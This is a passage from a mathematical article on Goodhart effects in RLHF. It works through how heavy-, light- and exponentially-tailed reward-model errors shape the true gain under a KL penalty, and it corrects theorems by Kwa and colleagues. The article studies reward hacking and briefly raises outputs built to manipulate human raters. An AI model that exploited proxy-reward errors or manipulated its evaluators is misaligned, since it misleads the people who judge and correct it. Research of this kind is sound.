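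Just below 10,000, F̄(t) is still e^(−100), so each unit of reward takes 100/10,000 = 0.01 nats of KL. At 10,000, F̄(t) drops to e^(−10,000) and the ratio of KL to reward jumps back to 1. It then falls to 0.0001 just below 100 million before jumping to 1 again. The ratio's lower limit is zero, so M(θ) is infinite for every positive θ and the reward is heavy-tailed.

Kwa and colleagues' stricter definition of a heavy tail excludes this reward, because it requires the ratio to tend to zero along all levels. But the proof of Theorem 1 needs only occasional levels at which a policy can gain reward with little KL, since we can choose t. A policy that produces the output with reward 100 million once in 10 million responses gains 10 points with a KL of about 0.001 nats. *Exponential decay of measures and Tauberian theorems* gives conditions under which the ratio has a limit, based on how the Laplace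 transform (the moment-generating function with the sign of θ reversed) behaves near the point where it becomes infinite.

The same reward shows why Theorem 1 doesn't require subexponentiality. The reward is not subexponential, because draws of 100 and 10 add up to more than 100, and such a pair is far more likely than a single draw above 100. The theorem still applies because its proof never adds two draws together.

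Subexponentiality matters when we instead model optimization as selecting outputs with U above a threshold, where X and V are independent. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* proves that if X is subexponential and V has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average of V among the selected outputs returns to its original value as the threshold rises. It also notes that with very jumpy tails this average may have no limit. For example, suppose X has the distribution above and V is standard normal. Nearly all outputs scoring above 102 have X = 100 and V above 2, so V averages about 2.4 among them. Nearly all outputs scoring above 5,000 have X = 10,000, and V averages about zero among them.

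Jumps also affect whether developers can make a heavy-tailed reward light-tailed by scoring each output with the lower of two reward models. If the two scores are independent under π0, the probability that both exceed t is the product of their tail functions, so the KL needed per unit of reward is the sum of the amounts for each score. The lower of two Pareto scores with index 3 is Pareto with index 6, which requires more KL for the same reward but is still heavy-tailed. Foss, Scheutzow and Tarasenko (2026), in *Only Segmented Heavy Tails Can Produce a Light-Tailed Minimum*, prove that the lower of two independent heavy-tailed variables can be light-tailed only if each has stretches where its KL per unit of reward stays above some fixed positive number, and the ratio of a stretch's top to its bottom tends to infinity. One variable can then require a lot of KL per unit of reward where the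 other requires little. No subexponential distribution has such stretches, so taking the lower score won't produce a light tail from the usual heavy-tailed distributions. Reward models trained on similar data would probably also make related errors, so taking the lower score would increase the required KL by less.

### The earlier result in risk measurement

Kruse and colleagues' result on worst-case losses came nine years before *Catastrophic Goodhart*. Their result is stronger in one respect, because its averages are infinite rather than just arbitrarily large.

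If the reference density is e^(−φ(x)), an alternative distribution with finite entropy has finite divergence from the reference exactly when the average of φ under the alternative is finite. For a normal reference, φ grows like x², so an alternative at finite divergence must have a finite second moment. For an exponential reference, φ is linear, so the alternative must have a finite mean, which again makes the exponential the boundary case.

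For the Weibull with shape 1/2, φ grows only like √x. An alternative distribution whose density falls like 1/x² has an infinite average, but its average of √x is finite, and so is its KL divergence from the Weibull. We can make the divergence as small as we like by drawing from the alternative with a small probability δ and from the Weibull otherwise. Because KL divergence is convex, this mixture's divergence is at most δ times that of the alternative, but the mixture's average is still infinite.

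Kruse and colleagues restrict their analysis to regular families such as the lognormal, Weibull and power-law distributions, so Theorem 1 covers heavy tails that their analysis does not. They also point to hints of the problem in three earlier papers. In one, Glasserman and Xu (2014) used KL divergence to measure how wrong a financial model might be and derived an explicit form for the worst case.

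In risk measurement, an infinite worst case mainly indicates that the KL ball (the set of all models within the allowed divergence) contains implausible models. Kruse and colleagues call the resulting analysis "overly pessimistic" unless the true expected loss really could be infinite. This is less reassuring for RLHF, because actual losses may have nothing pushing them towards the worst model in the ball, but training does push a policy towards high proxy reward. The objective therefore favors distributions that a risk analyst might dismiss.

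By the same formula, the highest probability α that a policy can give to rewards above x within a KL budget ε is the solution of α log(α/F̄(x)) = ε. *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* (2021) shows that, for a power-law reference of index k, this probability falls only like ε/(k log x). For the Pareto of index 3, a budget of 0.01 nats can raise the probability of a reward above one million from 10⁻¹⁸ to about 3 in 10,000.

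## Why do large totals come from many small deviations or from one big jump?

The exponential tail also separates two ways that independent random draws can add up to an unusually large total. If the tail is lighter than exponential, the total usually comes from many draws that are each somewhat larger than normal, while if it is heavier, the total usually comes from one enormous draw and the rest are ordinary. Probability theorists worked this out long before RLHF, and their results also lead to exponential tilting and Theorem 1 by a different route.

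### Two draws that add up to 100

Suppose two independent draws add up to 100, and each draw has the Weibull tail exp(−t^q), which is the probability that it reaches t. An even split requires both draws to reach 50, which has probability exp(−2 × 50^q). A single jump requires one draw to reach 100 while the other stays near zero, which has probability of about exp(−100^q).

| Shape q | Even split | Single jump |
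|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,000 nats | 10,000 nats |
| 1 (exponential) | 100 nats | 100 nats |
| 1/2 | 14.1 nats | 10 nats |

At q = 1/2, the difference of 4.1 nats makes the single jump about 60 times as likely as the even split. Foss and colleagues work out the full distribution of one draw's share of a fixed total. As the total grows, the share approaches one half if q is above 1, and either 0 or 1 with equal probability if q is below 1. If q = 1, every share is equally likely, whatever the total.

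Nair and colleagues call the pattern of many small deviations the conspiracy principle and the pattern of one big jump the catastrophe principle. Wierman, in *An Introduction to Heavy Tails for ML Researchers*, illustrates them with a class of 50 students. If their heights add up to about 300 feet, many of them are probably a little over six feet tall. If their Instagram followers add up to 1,025,000, one student probably has about a million.

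The exponential only approximately separates tails that produce an even split from tails that produce one big jump. In *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables*, Lehtomaa (2015) shows that, under mild conditions, the outcome depends on which way the logarithm of the density curves far out in the tail. If it curves downward, the draws split the total evenly, and if it curves upward, one draw supplies nearly all of it. For example, a density proportional to e^(−x−√x) has a lighter tail than the exponential but produces a single big jump because its logarithm curves upward, while one proportional to e^(−x+√x) has a heavier tail but produces an even split because its logarithm curves downward.

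The factor e^(−x) doesn't affect how two draws divide a total of 100, because the product of their factors is e^(−100) for every division. Draws with density e^(−x−√x) therefore divide the total exactly as heavy-tailed draws with density e^(−√x) would. For the same reason, exponentially tilting a distribution never changes how its draws divide a fixed total.

### Many draws with light tails

Let μ be the mean of a distribution, let m be a higher number, and let P be the probability that n independent draws average at least m. *Cramér's theorem* states that

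−(log P)/n → I(m) as n grows,

so P is roughly e^(−nI(m)). Here I(m) is the function from the KL-budget problem, the least upper bound of θm − K(θ).

Dembo and Zeitouni (1991), in *Large Deviations and Applications*, prove the theorem from this formula, under some conditions on K. To bound P from below, they tilt the distribution until m becomes its ordinary average. Yu (2022), in *The Entropy Method in Large Deviation Theory*, starts instead from the smallest KL divergence at which a distribution can have an average of at least m. Yu proves that this minimum equals I(m) even when no tilted distribution has the required average. (Strictly, it is a greatest lower bound, which no distribution need attain.)

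One half of Yu's proof starts with the joint distribution of all n draws, given that their average is at least m. Conditioning multiplies the probability of every allowed outcome by 1/P, so this distribution's divergence from the original is −log P. Because the original draws are independent, that divergence is at least n times the divergence of a single draw's conditional distribution. Each draw has a conditional mean of at least m, so its divergence is at least I(m). Therefore −log P is at least nI(m).

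This argument also implies the *Gibbs conditioning principle*. When n is large and the draws have an unusually high average m, each draw looks like a draw from the exponentially tilted distribution with average m, if there is one. This is because −log P is close to nI(m) for large n, so a single draw's conditional distribution must have almost the smallest divergence possible for its average. The tilted distribution is the only one with the smallest divergence, so the conditional distribution must be close to it.

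For example, suppose 100 draws from an exponential distribution with mean 1 add up to 200. Each then looks like a draw from an exponential with mean 2. The largest draw averages about 10.4, or 5% of the total. Two exponential draws can divide a total in any proportion, but among 100 draws, no single one is likely to make up most of the total.

The principle gives another interpretation of the optimal policy in RLHF. Suppose a developer samples a very large batch of outputs from π0 and, by chance, their average reward is m instead of the usual μ. An output picked at random from this batch follows approximately the policy that reaches average reward m with the least KL divergence.

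*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) applies large-deviation theory within a single response. It compares the tilted policy with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from π0 and keeps the one with the highest reward. In the paper's model, a response has L steps and its reward is a sum of terms that each depend on two neighbouring steps. Setting n = e^(Lδ) keeps the divergence of best-of-n from π0 below Lδ nats, and the tilted policy gets a KL budget of Lδ. As L grows, the divergence between the two distributions, divided by L, goes to zero.

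This fits the Gibbs principle, because keeping the best of e^(Lδ) responses is much like conditioning on an average reward per step that π0 reaches with probability e^(−Lδ). Earlier work proved the result for independent tokens, and Balasundaram and Rameshwar extended it to tokens that each depend on a fixed number of previous ones. The divergence per step has to vanish, but the total divergence can still grow with L. The reward terms in their model take finitely many values, which rules out heavy tails.

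### Many draws with heavy tails

If the distribution is heavy-tailed, I(m) is zero for every m above the mean. Dembo and Zeitouni set this result as an exercise, and it restates Theorem 1 of Kwa and colleagues. For sums, this result means that the probability of a high average falls more slowly than any exponential in n. No tilted distribution exists at any positive θ, so the Gibbs principle no longer describes the individual draws.

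For subexponential distributions, the *principle of a single big jump* describes them instead. Foss and colleagues state it for positive variables as follows. For any fixed number of draws n,

P(X₁ + … + Xₙ > t) / P(max(X₁, …, Xₙ) > t) → 1 as t grows.

Both probabilities are approximately nF̄(t), so the total almost never exceeds a very high level unless one draw exceeds it alone.

*Conditional Distribution of Heavy Tailed Random Variables on Large Deviations* (Armendáriz and Loulakis, 2009) describes the joint distribution of n heavy-tailed draws, given that their sum exceeds a high level x. The largest draw behaves like a single draw conditioned to exceed x, and the other n − 1 behave like independent draws from the original distribution. With light tails, by contrast, conditioning on a large sum changes every draw's distribution.

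#### A comparison with 100 draws

The table gives the chance that 100 draws add up to at least 100 more than their expected total, and the chance that at least one draw exceeds its own mean by 100.

| Distribution of each draw | Total is 100 above its mean | Some draw is 100 above its mean |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, variance 1 | 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴ | about 10⁻²¹⁷² |
| Exponential, rate 1 | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴² |
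| Pareto, index 3 | about 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.6 × 10⁻⁵ |

For the exponential, I(2) = 2 − 1 − log 2 = 0.307, so Cramér's theorem gives an estimate of about e^(−30.7), or 4.7 × 10⁻¹⁴, for the probability. A sharper version that Yu presents divides this by √(200π), about 25, giving 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is very close to the true value. A single jump is about 10²⁷ times less likely. For the Pareto, the probability of a total this large is almost the same as the probability of a single jump, because nearly every such total comes from one jump. A normal approximation with the Pareto's variance would give a probability of about 4 × 10⁻³¹.

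The Pareto case also reproduces the policy used to prove Theorem 1. Suppose a batch of n draws has an average c above normal. A draw picked at random from it is an ordinary draw from π0 with probability 1 − 1/n, and with probability 1/n it is the single enormous draw, whose reward is above roughly t = cn. The policy in the proof raises the total probability of rewards above t to α = c/t, which is also 1/n. With n = 100 and c = 1, this policy raises the average reward by about 1.5 points at a divergence of about 0.08 nats.

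#### When both patterns matter

A moderately large total can arise either way. For the 100 Pareto draws, the probability of a total 20 above its mean is about 1% under both the normal approximation, which represents many small deviations, and the single-jump estimate. *Collective vs. individual behaviour for sums of i.i.d. random variables* (2023) examines this crossover for Pareto-like tails with finite variance. As the number of draws grows, the largest draw very likely supplies either almost none of the excess or almost all of it.

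Some light-tailed distributions show both patterns, depending on how large the average is. For the density proportional to e^(−x−√x), tilts exist only up to θ = 1, where the tilted density is proportional to e^(−√x) and has a mean of 6. If many draws average less than 6, they share the excess as the Gibbs principle describes. No tilt has a mean above 6, and another part of Dembo and Zeitouni's exercise shows that I(m) = I(6) + (m − 6) for m > 6, so I(m) rises by one nat per extra point. At such averages, nearly all the draws follow the tilted distribution with mean 6, and a single draw supplies most of the remainder.

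### Value and error as the two draws

If true utility V and error X are independent under π0, a single output's proxy reward U = V + X is a sum of two independent draws. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* uses this to explain what usually makes up a very high score.

Suppose the score is U = V + X, where the output's value V is normal with variance 1 and the error X is normal with variance 4. Reaching U = 10 takes at least 2 + 8 = 10 nats, with V = 2 and X = 8. It takes 12.5 nats with X alone and 50 with V alone. At the 10-nat minimum, the score exaggerates the output's value, but the output is still better than average.

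If V and X instead have the same heavy-tailed distribution, a very high score comes almost entirely from value or almost entirely from error, with equal probability. On a plot of V against X, lines of equal probability bulge outward when the tails are lighter than exponential, so the most likely point with a given total lies between the axes. When the tails are heavier than exponential, the lines curve inward and the most likely point is near one of the axes.

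With heavy tails, small differences between V and X can decide the outcome. In one of the article's examples, V goes only half as far as X at any given level of rarity, and the average of V among the selected outputs eventually returns to normal. The Weibull tail with shape 1/2 behaves this way. Suppose X exceeds t with probability exp(−√t) and V does so with probability exp(−√(2t)). At t = 100 these probabilities are exp(−10) and about exp(−14.1), so V alone exceeds 100 about 1.6% as often as X does. At t = 10,000 they are exp(−100) and about exp(−141), and the ratio is about 10⁻¹⁸.

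If X is instead Pareto with index 3 and V is half as large at every percentile, V exceeds any high level one eighth as often as X. The lemma on independent variables in *The principle of a single big jump* covers tails that differ by a constant factor, as these do. A large V accounts for one in nine very high scores, however high the threshold, so the average of V keeps rising as the threshold does. Heavy-tailed error therefore removes the gain from this kind of selection only if its tail is sufficiently heavier than V's.

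Selecting outputs above a threshold is related to optimizing with a KL penalty, but the two can give different results. For selection, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* proves that if X has a lighter-than-exponential tail and V has no upper limit, the average of V among selected outputs grows without bound as the threshold rises. This positive result accompanies the negative one described earlier.

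The weakest assumption here is that the value V and the error X are independent. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* notes that ambitious plans may vary more in value and also be harder to evaluate, so large values and large errors would occur together. Formal proofs may be an exception, since even a very good one can be easy to check. A reviewer of the article objects more strongly that a proposal containing superhumanly clever manipulation would completely break the usual relationship between quality and human ratings. The error would then depend on what the output was designed to do, and treating V and X as independent could give the wrong answer whatever their individual tails.

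## How much true gain survives Gaussian or lighter errors?

Suppose the error X is independent of the true utility V and has a tail lighter than exponential. Under a fixed KL penalty, such an error doesn't reduce the true gain, no matter how large the error is. It only increases the KL divergence at which the policy achieves that gain.

### Value and error tilt separately

Tilting multiplies the probability of an output with V = v and X = x by e^(θ(v + x)), apart from rescaling. This factor is the product of e^(θv) and e^(θx). If V and X are independent under π0, the probability of the pair (v, x) is also a product, so the tilted distribution is

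[p_V(v) e^(θv) / M_V(θ)] × [p_X(x) e^(θx) / M_X(θ)],

where p_V and p_X are the distributions of V and X under π0. V and X are therefore still independent under the optimal policy, and V has exactly the distribution it would have if developers had tilted by V itself. Because V has mean zero under π0, the true gain is

E_π*[V] = K_V'(1/β).

The error doesn't appear in this formula. It only has to be light-tailed enough for the optimal policy to exist.

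For example, suppose 30% of a model's answers are correct, and V is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. At β = 1/2, tilting multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e², which raises the share of correct answers to 76%. If the error is normal and independent of V, this share is the same whether the error's standard deviation is 0.1 or 10.

The difference is in the KL divergence, which is the sum of one part for each variable:

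KL(π*‖π0) = [θK_V'(θ) − K_V(θ)] + [θK_X'(θ) − K_X(θ)].

In the example, the error contributes 0.02 nats to the divergence when its standard deviation is 0.1, and 200 nats when it is 10. Developers get the same true gain in both cases if they hold β fixed, but if they hold the divergence fixed, a larger error requires a smaller θ, which reduces the true gain.

### Gaussian value and error

Let V and X be independent and normal, with mean zero and variances σ_V² and σ_X². The formulas above give

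true gain = σ_V²/β,

rise in average error = σ_X²/β,

KL = (σ_V² + σ_X²)/(2β²).

The true gain and the rise in error keep the same ratio at every β, so optimizing harder never makes the true gain fall. Solving the last equation for β at a KL budget of ε nats gives

true gain = σ_V² √(2ε/(σ_V² + σ_X²)).

With σ_V = 1 and σ_X = 2, as in the earlier example of a score of 10, and a budget of 10 nats, the best policy has β = 1/2. It reaches the same split on average, using 2 nats to raise the true value by 2 and the other 8 nats to raise the error by 8. Without error, the same budget would give a true gain of √20 ≈ 4.47. Reaching that gain despite the error would take 50 nats.

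By the earlier bound for a normal reward, no policy can gain more than 4.47 in this example. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) also prove this bound for true reward in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. The Gaussian formula equals the bound multiplied by the correlation between U and V under π0, which is 1/√5 = 0.447 here.

At a fixed β, the policy tilted by the proxy and the policy tilted by V have the same average V, but they can still differ greatly. *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (Karczewski, Blohm and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the two rewards are jointly normal and the tilt strength is 1, the KL divergence between the two policies is half the variance of the error. At strength θ, the divergence is θ²σ_X²/2, or 8 nats in the example, which equals the part of the budget that goes to the error.

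Selecting outputs with high U raises the average of V, as tilting does, but weakens V's correlation with the proxy. In the example, outputs with U above a high threshold m have an average V of about m/5, which grows without limit as m rises. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) reports that the correlation between U and V among those outputs shrinks to zero, and its formula gives about 1.12/m here. The correlation shrinks because the selected outputs have nearly equal values of U, so differences in U predict little of the variation in V. The paper calls this combination of a growing average and a vanishing correlation "benign" Goodhart. Tilting a normal distribution moves its mean without changing its variance, so the correlation under the tilted policy stays at 0.447.

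### Bounded errors and other light tails

For other independent errors, the true gain at a fixed β is still K_V'(1/β), and we only need to know how fast the error's part of the divergence grows with θ.

A bounded error accounts for little of the divergence when the budget is large, because tilting harder can hardly raise the error once most outputs have errors near the maximum. For an error uniform between −b and b, the divergence due to the error is about log(2bθ) − 1 when θ is large, while the divergence due to a normal V grows like θ².

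For an error with a Weibull tail exp(−t^q) and q above 1, tilting concentrates the error near the level t that maximizes θt − t^q. This level is t = (θ/q)^(1/(q−1)), and the divergence due to the error is approximately

t^q = (θ/q)^(q/(q−1)).

The exponent q/(q−1) is below 2 when q is above 2, so at large budgets nearly all the divergence goes to a normal V, and the true gain approaches the no-error ceiling. When q is between 1 and 2, the exponent is above 2 and nearly all the divergence goes to the error. The true gain then grows only like

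σ_V² q ε^(1 − 1/q).

The table gives the true gain for a standard normal V and several independent errors.

| Error X | KL due to the error | True gain at 10 nats | True gain at 1,000 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.47 | 44.7 |
| Weibull, shape 3 | about (θ/3)^1.5 | 4.25 | 43.5 |
| Uniform, variance 4 | about log(6.9θ) − 1 | 3.92 | 44.6 |
| Weibull, shape 3/2 | about (θ/1.5)³ | 2.85 | 14.5 |
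| Normal, variance 4 | 2θ² | 2.00 | 20.0 |

The uniform and normal errors have the same variance, but at 1,000 nats the normal error halves the gain while the uniform error has almost no effect. The Weibull error with shape 3/2 has a variance of only 0.38. It reduces the gain less than the normal error does at 10 nats, but more at 1,000. By then, the average Weibull error has risen by about 92 points and the true utility by 14.5. As q falls towards 1, the exponent 1 − 1/q falls towards zero, so a larger budget adds less true gain.

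### Does the true gain grow without limit?

Kwa and colleagues formalize their claim about light-tailed errors in Theorem 4. If V and X are both light-tailed, V is unbounded, and U has a continuous distribution, the average of V under the optimal policy should go to infinity as β goes to zero.

This statement leaves out independence, which is a condition in both the heading above it and the paper's discussion of limitations. Without independence, the theorem is false. For example, let V be standard normal and let X = −2V. Both are light-tailed, V is unbounded, and U = −V is continuous. A higher score then always means a worse output, and the average of V under the optimal policy is −1/β, which goes to minus infinity as β goes to 0.

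Two other conditions need tightening. V must be unbounded above, since no policy can raise the average of V past V's maximum. "Light-tailed" must also mean lighter than any exponential, because with an exponential tail no optimal policy exists once β is small enough.

The printed proof has a gap even if we assume independence. It splits the outputs of the optimal policy at the median proxy reward, c. Half of them score above c, and their average V is at least the overall average, so

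E[V] ≥ ½ E[V | U < c] + ½ E[V].

The proof then takes β to zero and derives an infinite E[V] from the claim that the first term on the right is c and the second is infinite. But the second term is infinite only if E[V] is, so the argument is circular. Subtracting ½ E[V] from both sides shows only that the average V is at least as high as the average among lower-scoring outputs, which is also true of policies with a small true gain.

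The factorization gives a short proof for independent V and X whose moment-generating functions are finite everywhere. The true gain is K_V'(θ), and we need to show that it passes any level c. Let p be the probability under π0 that V exceeds c, which is positive because V has no upper limit. These outputs alone contribute at least p e^(θc) to M_V(θ), so

K_V(θ) ≥ θc + log p.

K_V is convex and K_V(0) = 0, so its slope at θ is at least its average slope between 0 and θ:

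K_V'(θ) ≥ K_V(θ)/θ ≥ c + (log p)/θ.

As β goes to zero, θ goes to infinity and the last term vanishes. The true gain therefore eventually exceeds any level below c, and since c was arbitrary, it goes to infinity. If V does have a maximum, the same argument shows that its average approaches that maximum.

This proof doesn't need U to be continuous, and it allows the error's tail to fall in jumps. Kwa and colleagues have to restrict such jumps in their corresponding theorem about selection.

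### When the error depends on the value

If X depends on V, the error no longer cancels. *Steered Not Stirred* (Sargood, Gallup and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any bounded proxy, the true gain is the covariance under π0 between V and the tilt weight e^(θU)/M(θ), where M is the moment-generating function of U. The same calculation works for unbounded proxies when the averages are finite. For small θ, the gain is approximately θ times the covariance of V and U, so a slight tilt helps whenever the proxy and the truth are positively correlated.

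At larger θ, the whole distribution of the error matters. Tilting multiplies the probability of V = v by

e^(θv) × E[e^(θX) | V = v].

If the error is independent of V, the second factor is the same for every v, so rescaling removes it. Otherwise, the factor gives more weight to values of V that come with large overestimates.

When V and X are jointly normal with covariance c, the true gain is (σ_V² + c)/β. It is negative if c is below −σ_V², as in the example X = −2V. For selection on U above m, Majka and El-Mhamdi find that the average V is approximately

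m (σ_V² + c)/(σ_V² + σ_X² + 2c).

They conclude that dependence between light-tailed value and error doesn't change the kind of outcome. But they assume that V has a larger variance than X, which makes σ_V² + c positive. Their formula would give −m for X = −2V, a case this assumption excludes.

We can't drop the assumption that the error is fully independent of V just because the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every value of V. Kwa and colleagues show this for selection with an example in which V is standard normal, and the error X is normal with variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1 and exactly zero otherwise. Almost all very high scores then come from outputs with large errors, all of which have V between −1 and 1.

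Kwa and colleagues give 0 as the limiting average of V among the selected outputs, but it should be 1. To pass a threshold t, an output with V = v needs an error of at least t − v. The chance of such an error grows with v roughly like e^(tv/4), so for large t nearly all the selected outputs have V just below 1. The error therefore limits the gain in this example but doesn't eliminate it. If the noise is moved to outputs with V between −1 and 0, the limit becomes 0, and selecting on a high enough score gives no true gain.

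The same limits hold under a KL penalty. The second factor above is e^(2θ²) where the error is normal with variance 4, and 1 where the error is zero. For large θ, the noisy outputs' advantage outweighs any advantage from a higher V, because 2θ² grows quadratically in θ, while the exponent in e^(θv) grows only linearly. The table shows the true gain when the noise affects all outputs equally and when it affects only some.

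| Penalty β | Noise on all outputs | Noise only for V from −1 to 1 | Noise only for V from −1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 0.49 | −0.28 |
| 1/5 | 5 | 0.77 | −0.18 |
| Limit as β → 0 | infinite | 1 | 0 |

In the last column, the true gain rises, turns negative and then returns to zero, even though every error is normal or zero and the proxy is unbiased at every V. If only outputs with V between −2 and −1 had noise, the true gain would approach −1 instead. Removing the noise from good outputs makes the proxy more accurate, but it also stops the true gain from growing without limit, because the noisy bad outputs now have the highest scores.

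Bounded errors are safer because they can reduce the training objective by only a limited amount, however they depend on V. Suppose X always lies between −b and b. For any policy, replacing U with V changes the objective by at most b. The optimal policy for U therefore comes within 2b of the best possible objective for V, and its true gain is at least βK_V(1/β) − 2b. For a standard normal V, this bound is 1/(2β) − 2b, which still goes to infinity as β goes to zero. With b = 1 and β = 0.1, the true gain is at least 3, compared with 10 if X and V are independent.

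Real reward models probably don't have errors that are independent of the true reward. Independent normal errors can explain why the true reward in the experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton at first rose roughly like the square root of the KL divergence, but not why it later fell. Kwa and colleagues found open reward models to be consistent with light tails, and they think the true reward fell because it and the error were dependent. Optimizing for high error may favor features that make an output worse. They also say the reward models in those experiments might have had heavy-tailed errors.

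Limited training data also makes an unlimited gain unrealistic. Aouad and colleagues model responses with independent normal true rewards and a policy that learns about them only from M pairwise comparisons. A response that appears in no comparison has an average expected reward, so the policy can only gain by choosing among the 2M or fewer responses that do appear. Its true gain is at most

σ_V √(2 log(1 + 2pM)),

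where p is the probability that a given response suits the prompt. Even with p = 1 and 300,000 comparisons, this is 5.2 standard deviations, however weak the KL penalty.

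## What happens when errors have exactly exponential tails?

If the error has an exponential tail, its moment-generating function is infinite for strong tilts, which limits the tilt strength and therefore the true gain. With lighter tails, an optimal policy exists however weak the penalty is, so the true gain can grow without limit as developers weaken the penalty.

### The critical penalty coefficient

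Let the error X be exponential with rate λ, so that it exceeds t with probability e^(−λt). Let V be independent of X with a lighter tail, such as a normal. Then

M(θ) = M_V(θ) × λ/(λ − θ) when θ is below λ,

and M(θ) is infinite otherwise. Since θ = 1/β, an optimal policy exists only if β is greater than 1/λ. This *critical penalty coefficient* equals the error's mean and its standard deviation. (The same threshold matters for finite lists of outputs, where an optimal policy always exists but can collapse onto a few of them.)

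When β is at or below the critical coefficient 1/λ, M(1/β) is infinite, so the training objective has no upper limit, as shown earlier. Tilting the policy with θ closer to λ keeps raising it. For β below 1/λ, the objective eventually grows in proportion to the policy's average reward, but at β = 1/λ it grows only logarithmically with average reward. For λ = 1 and a standard normal V, the tilts at θ = 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 raise the objective above its value at π0 by 3.5, 14.6 and 107 when β = 0.9, and by 2.8, 5.1 and 7.4 when β = 1.

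*Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an earlier online version of the work by Kwa and colleagues, attributes this lack of a maximum to heavy-tailed error. Exponential error has the same effect, but only when the penalty is too weak.

When the objective has no upper limit, a policy can make it arbitrarily high whether the true gain over the reference policy is positive, zero or negative. If the policy keeps V and X independent, its objective is the sum of a part for V and a part for X, and the part for X can be large enough to outweigh any finite loss in the part for V.

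### The limit on true gain

When β is above 1/λ, V and X tilt separately as before, and the true gain is K_V'(1/β). The gain rises as β falls, but it stays below K_V'(λ) because 1/β is less than λ. For a normal V, this limit is λσ_V².

The tilted error is exponential with rate λ − θ. Tilting raises its mean by θ/(λ(λ − θ)) and contributes θ/(λ − θ) + log(1 − θ/λ) to the divergence. Both quantities go to infinity as θ approaches λ. The table shows the results for λ = 1 and σ_V = 1.

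| Tilt strength 1/β | Penalty β | True gain | Rise in average error | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.43 |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 0.9 | 9 | 7.1 |
| 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 99 | 95 |
| 0.999 | 1.001 | 0.999 | 999 | 993 |

Increasing the KL divergence from 7.1 to 95 nats adds 90 points of error and 0.09 points of true utility. If the error were normal with the same variance, the gain in true utility would be 2.7 points at 7.1 nats and 9.7 points at 95 nats.

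The true gain levels off here but never falls, so exponential errors that are independent of V can't explain a decline in true reward during training. The divergence is very sensitive to β near the critical coefficient. Lowering β by 9%, from 1.11 to 1.01, multiplies the divergence by 13.

When errors have lighter tails than exponential, their size affects the divergence but not the true gain at a given β. When errors are exponential, their size also determines the highest possible true gain. In the earlier example, where 30% of answers are correct, tilting can multiply the odds of a correct answer by at most e^λ. If the error's standard deviation is 0.1, so that λ = 10, the share of correct answers can approach 99.99%. If the standard deviation is 1, the limit is 54%, and if it is 10, the limit is 32%.

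The true gain is still limited if V has an exponential tail with a rate μ higher than λ. For an exponential V, shifted to have mean zero, the limit is λ/(μ(μ − λ)), which is 0.5 for λ = 1 and μ = 2 and 9.1 for λ = 1 and μ = 1.1. If μ is lower than λ, the true gain can grow without limit while the rise in error stays bounded. If V and X have the same exponential distribution, each contributes half of any rise in the proxy.

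### Correcting the theorem on light-tailed errors

Theorem 4 of Kwa and colleagues fails for exponential errors because no optimal policy exists once β is small enough. At larger β, optimal policies exist, but their true gain stays below K_V'(λ) instead of growing without limit. The paper defines "heavy-tailed" but not "light-tailed", so a reader who takes "light-tailed" to mean "not heavy-tailed" would wrongly apply the theorem to exponential errors.

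Their two theorems about selecting outputs with U above a threshold don't cover exponential errors either. The negative result requires the error to be subexponential, which an exponential error is not. The positive result requires F̄(t + 1)/F̄(t) to go to zero, but for an exponential error this ratio is always e^(−λ).

Suppose errors have exactly exponential tails with rate λ. An output with V = v passes the threshold t if its error exceeds t − v, which has probability e^(−λ(t − v)) when v is below t. Selection therefore multiplies the probability of V = v by a factor proportional to e^(λv), as a tilt of strength λ would. Outputs with V above t are too rare to matter when t is large, so the average of V among the selected outputs approaches K_V'(λ), the same limit as under a KL penalty.

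For λ = 1 and a standard normal V, selecting outputs that score above 10 raises the average V by 1.0 and the average error by 9, with a KL divergence of 9.5 nats. A tilt that reaches the same average score raises the average V by 0.90, with a divergence of 7.2 nats. Each further point added to the threshold raises the average error by one point and V by almost nothing.

### Other errors with exponential tails

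Several familiar distributions have exponential tails without being exponential distributions. A Laplace distribution is an exponential mirrored around zero, a gamma distribution with shape 3 is the sum of three independent exponentials, and a logistic distribution resembles a normal near the middle. The table compares them at rate λ = 1, again with a standard normal V. The true gain is 0.9 at θ = 0.9 and 0.99 at θ = 0.99 in every row.

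| Error X | M_X(θ) for positive θ below 1 | Rise in error and KL at θ = 0.9 | Rise in error and KL at θ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1/(1 − θ) | 9 for 7.1 nats | 99 for 95 nats |
| Laplace | 1/(1 − θ²) | 9.5 for 7.3 nats | 99 for 95 nats |
| Logistic | πθ/sin(πθ) | 10.8 for 7.9 nats | 101 for 96 nats |
| Gamma, shape 3 | 1/(1 − θ)³ | 27 for 20.5 nats | 297 for 284 nats |

For any light-tailed error whose M_X(θ) becomes infinite above some finite θ, the limit on the true gain depends on the error only through λ. The rest of the distribution affects how much divergence it takes to get close to the limit. The gamma error takes about three times as much divergence as the exponential because each of its three components has to be tilted.

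### When the exponential is divided by a power

Suppose the error's density falls like e^(−λx)/x³. Tilting with θ = λ cancels the exponential factor and leaves a density that falls like 1/x³, which has a finite integral and a finite mean. An optimal policy therefore exists even at the critical coefficient, and it reaches the full true gain K_V'(λ) at a finite divergence. Problems arise only if developers allow more divergence than this.

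*Entropic Projections and Dominating Points* (Léonard, 2007) analyses in detail an example found by Imre Csiszár. The reference density is proportional to e^(−z)/(1 + z³) for positive z, and its average is about 0.50. The critical tilt, θ = 1, gives a density proportional to 1/(1 + z³), with an average of exactly 1 and a divergence of about 0.35 nats from the reference. Among distributions with any given average above 1, none has the smallest divergence.

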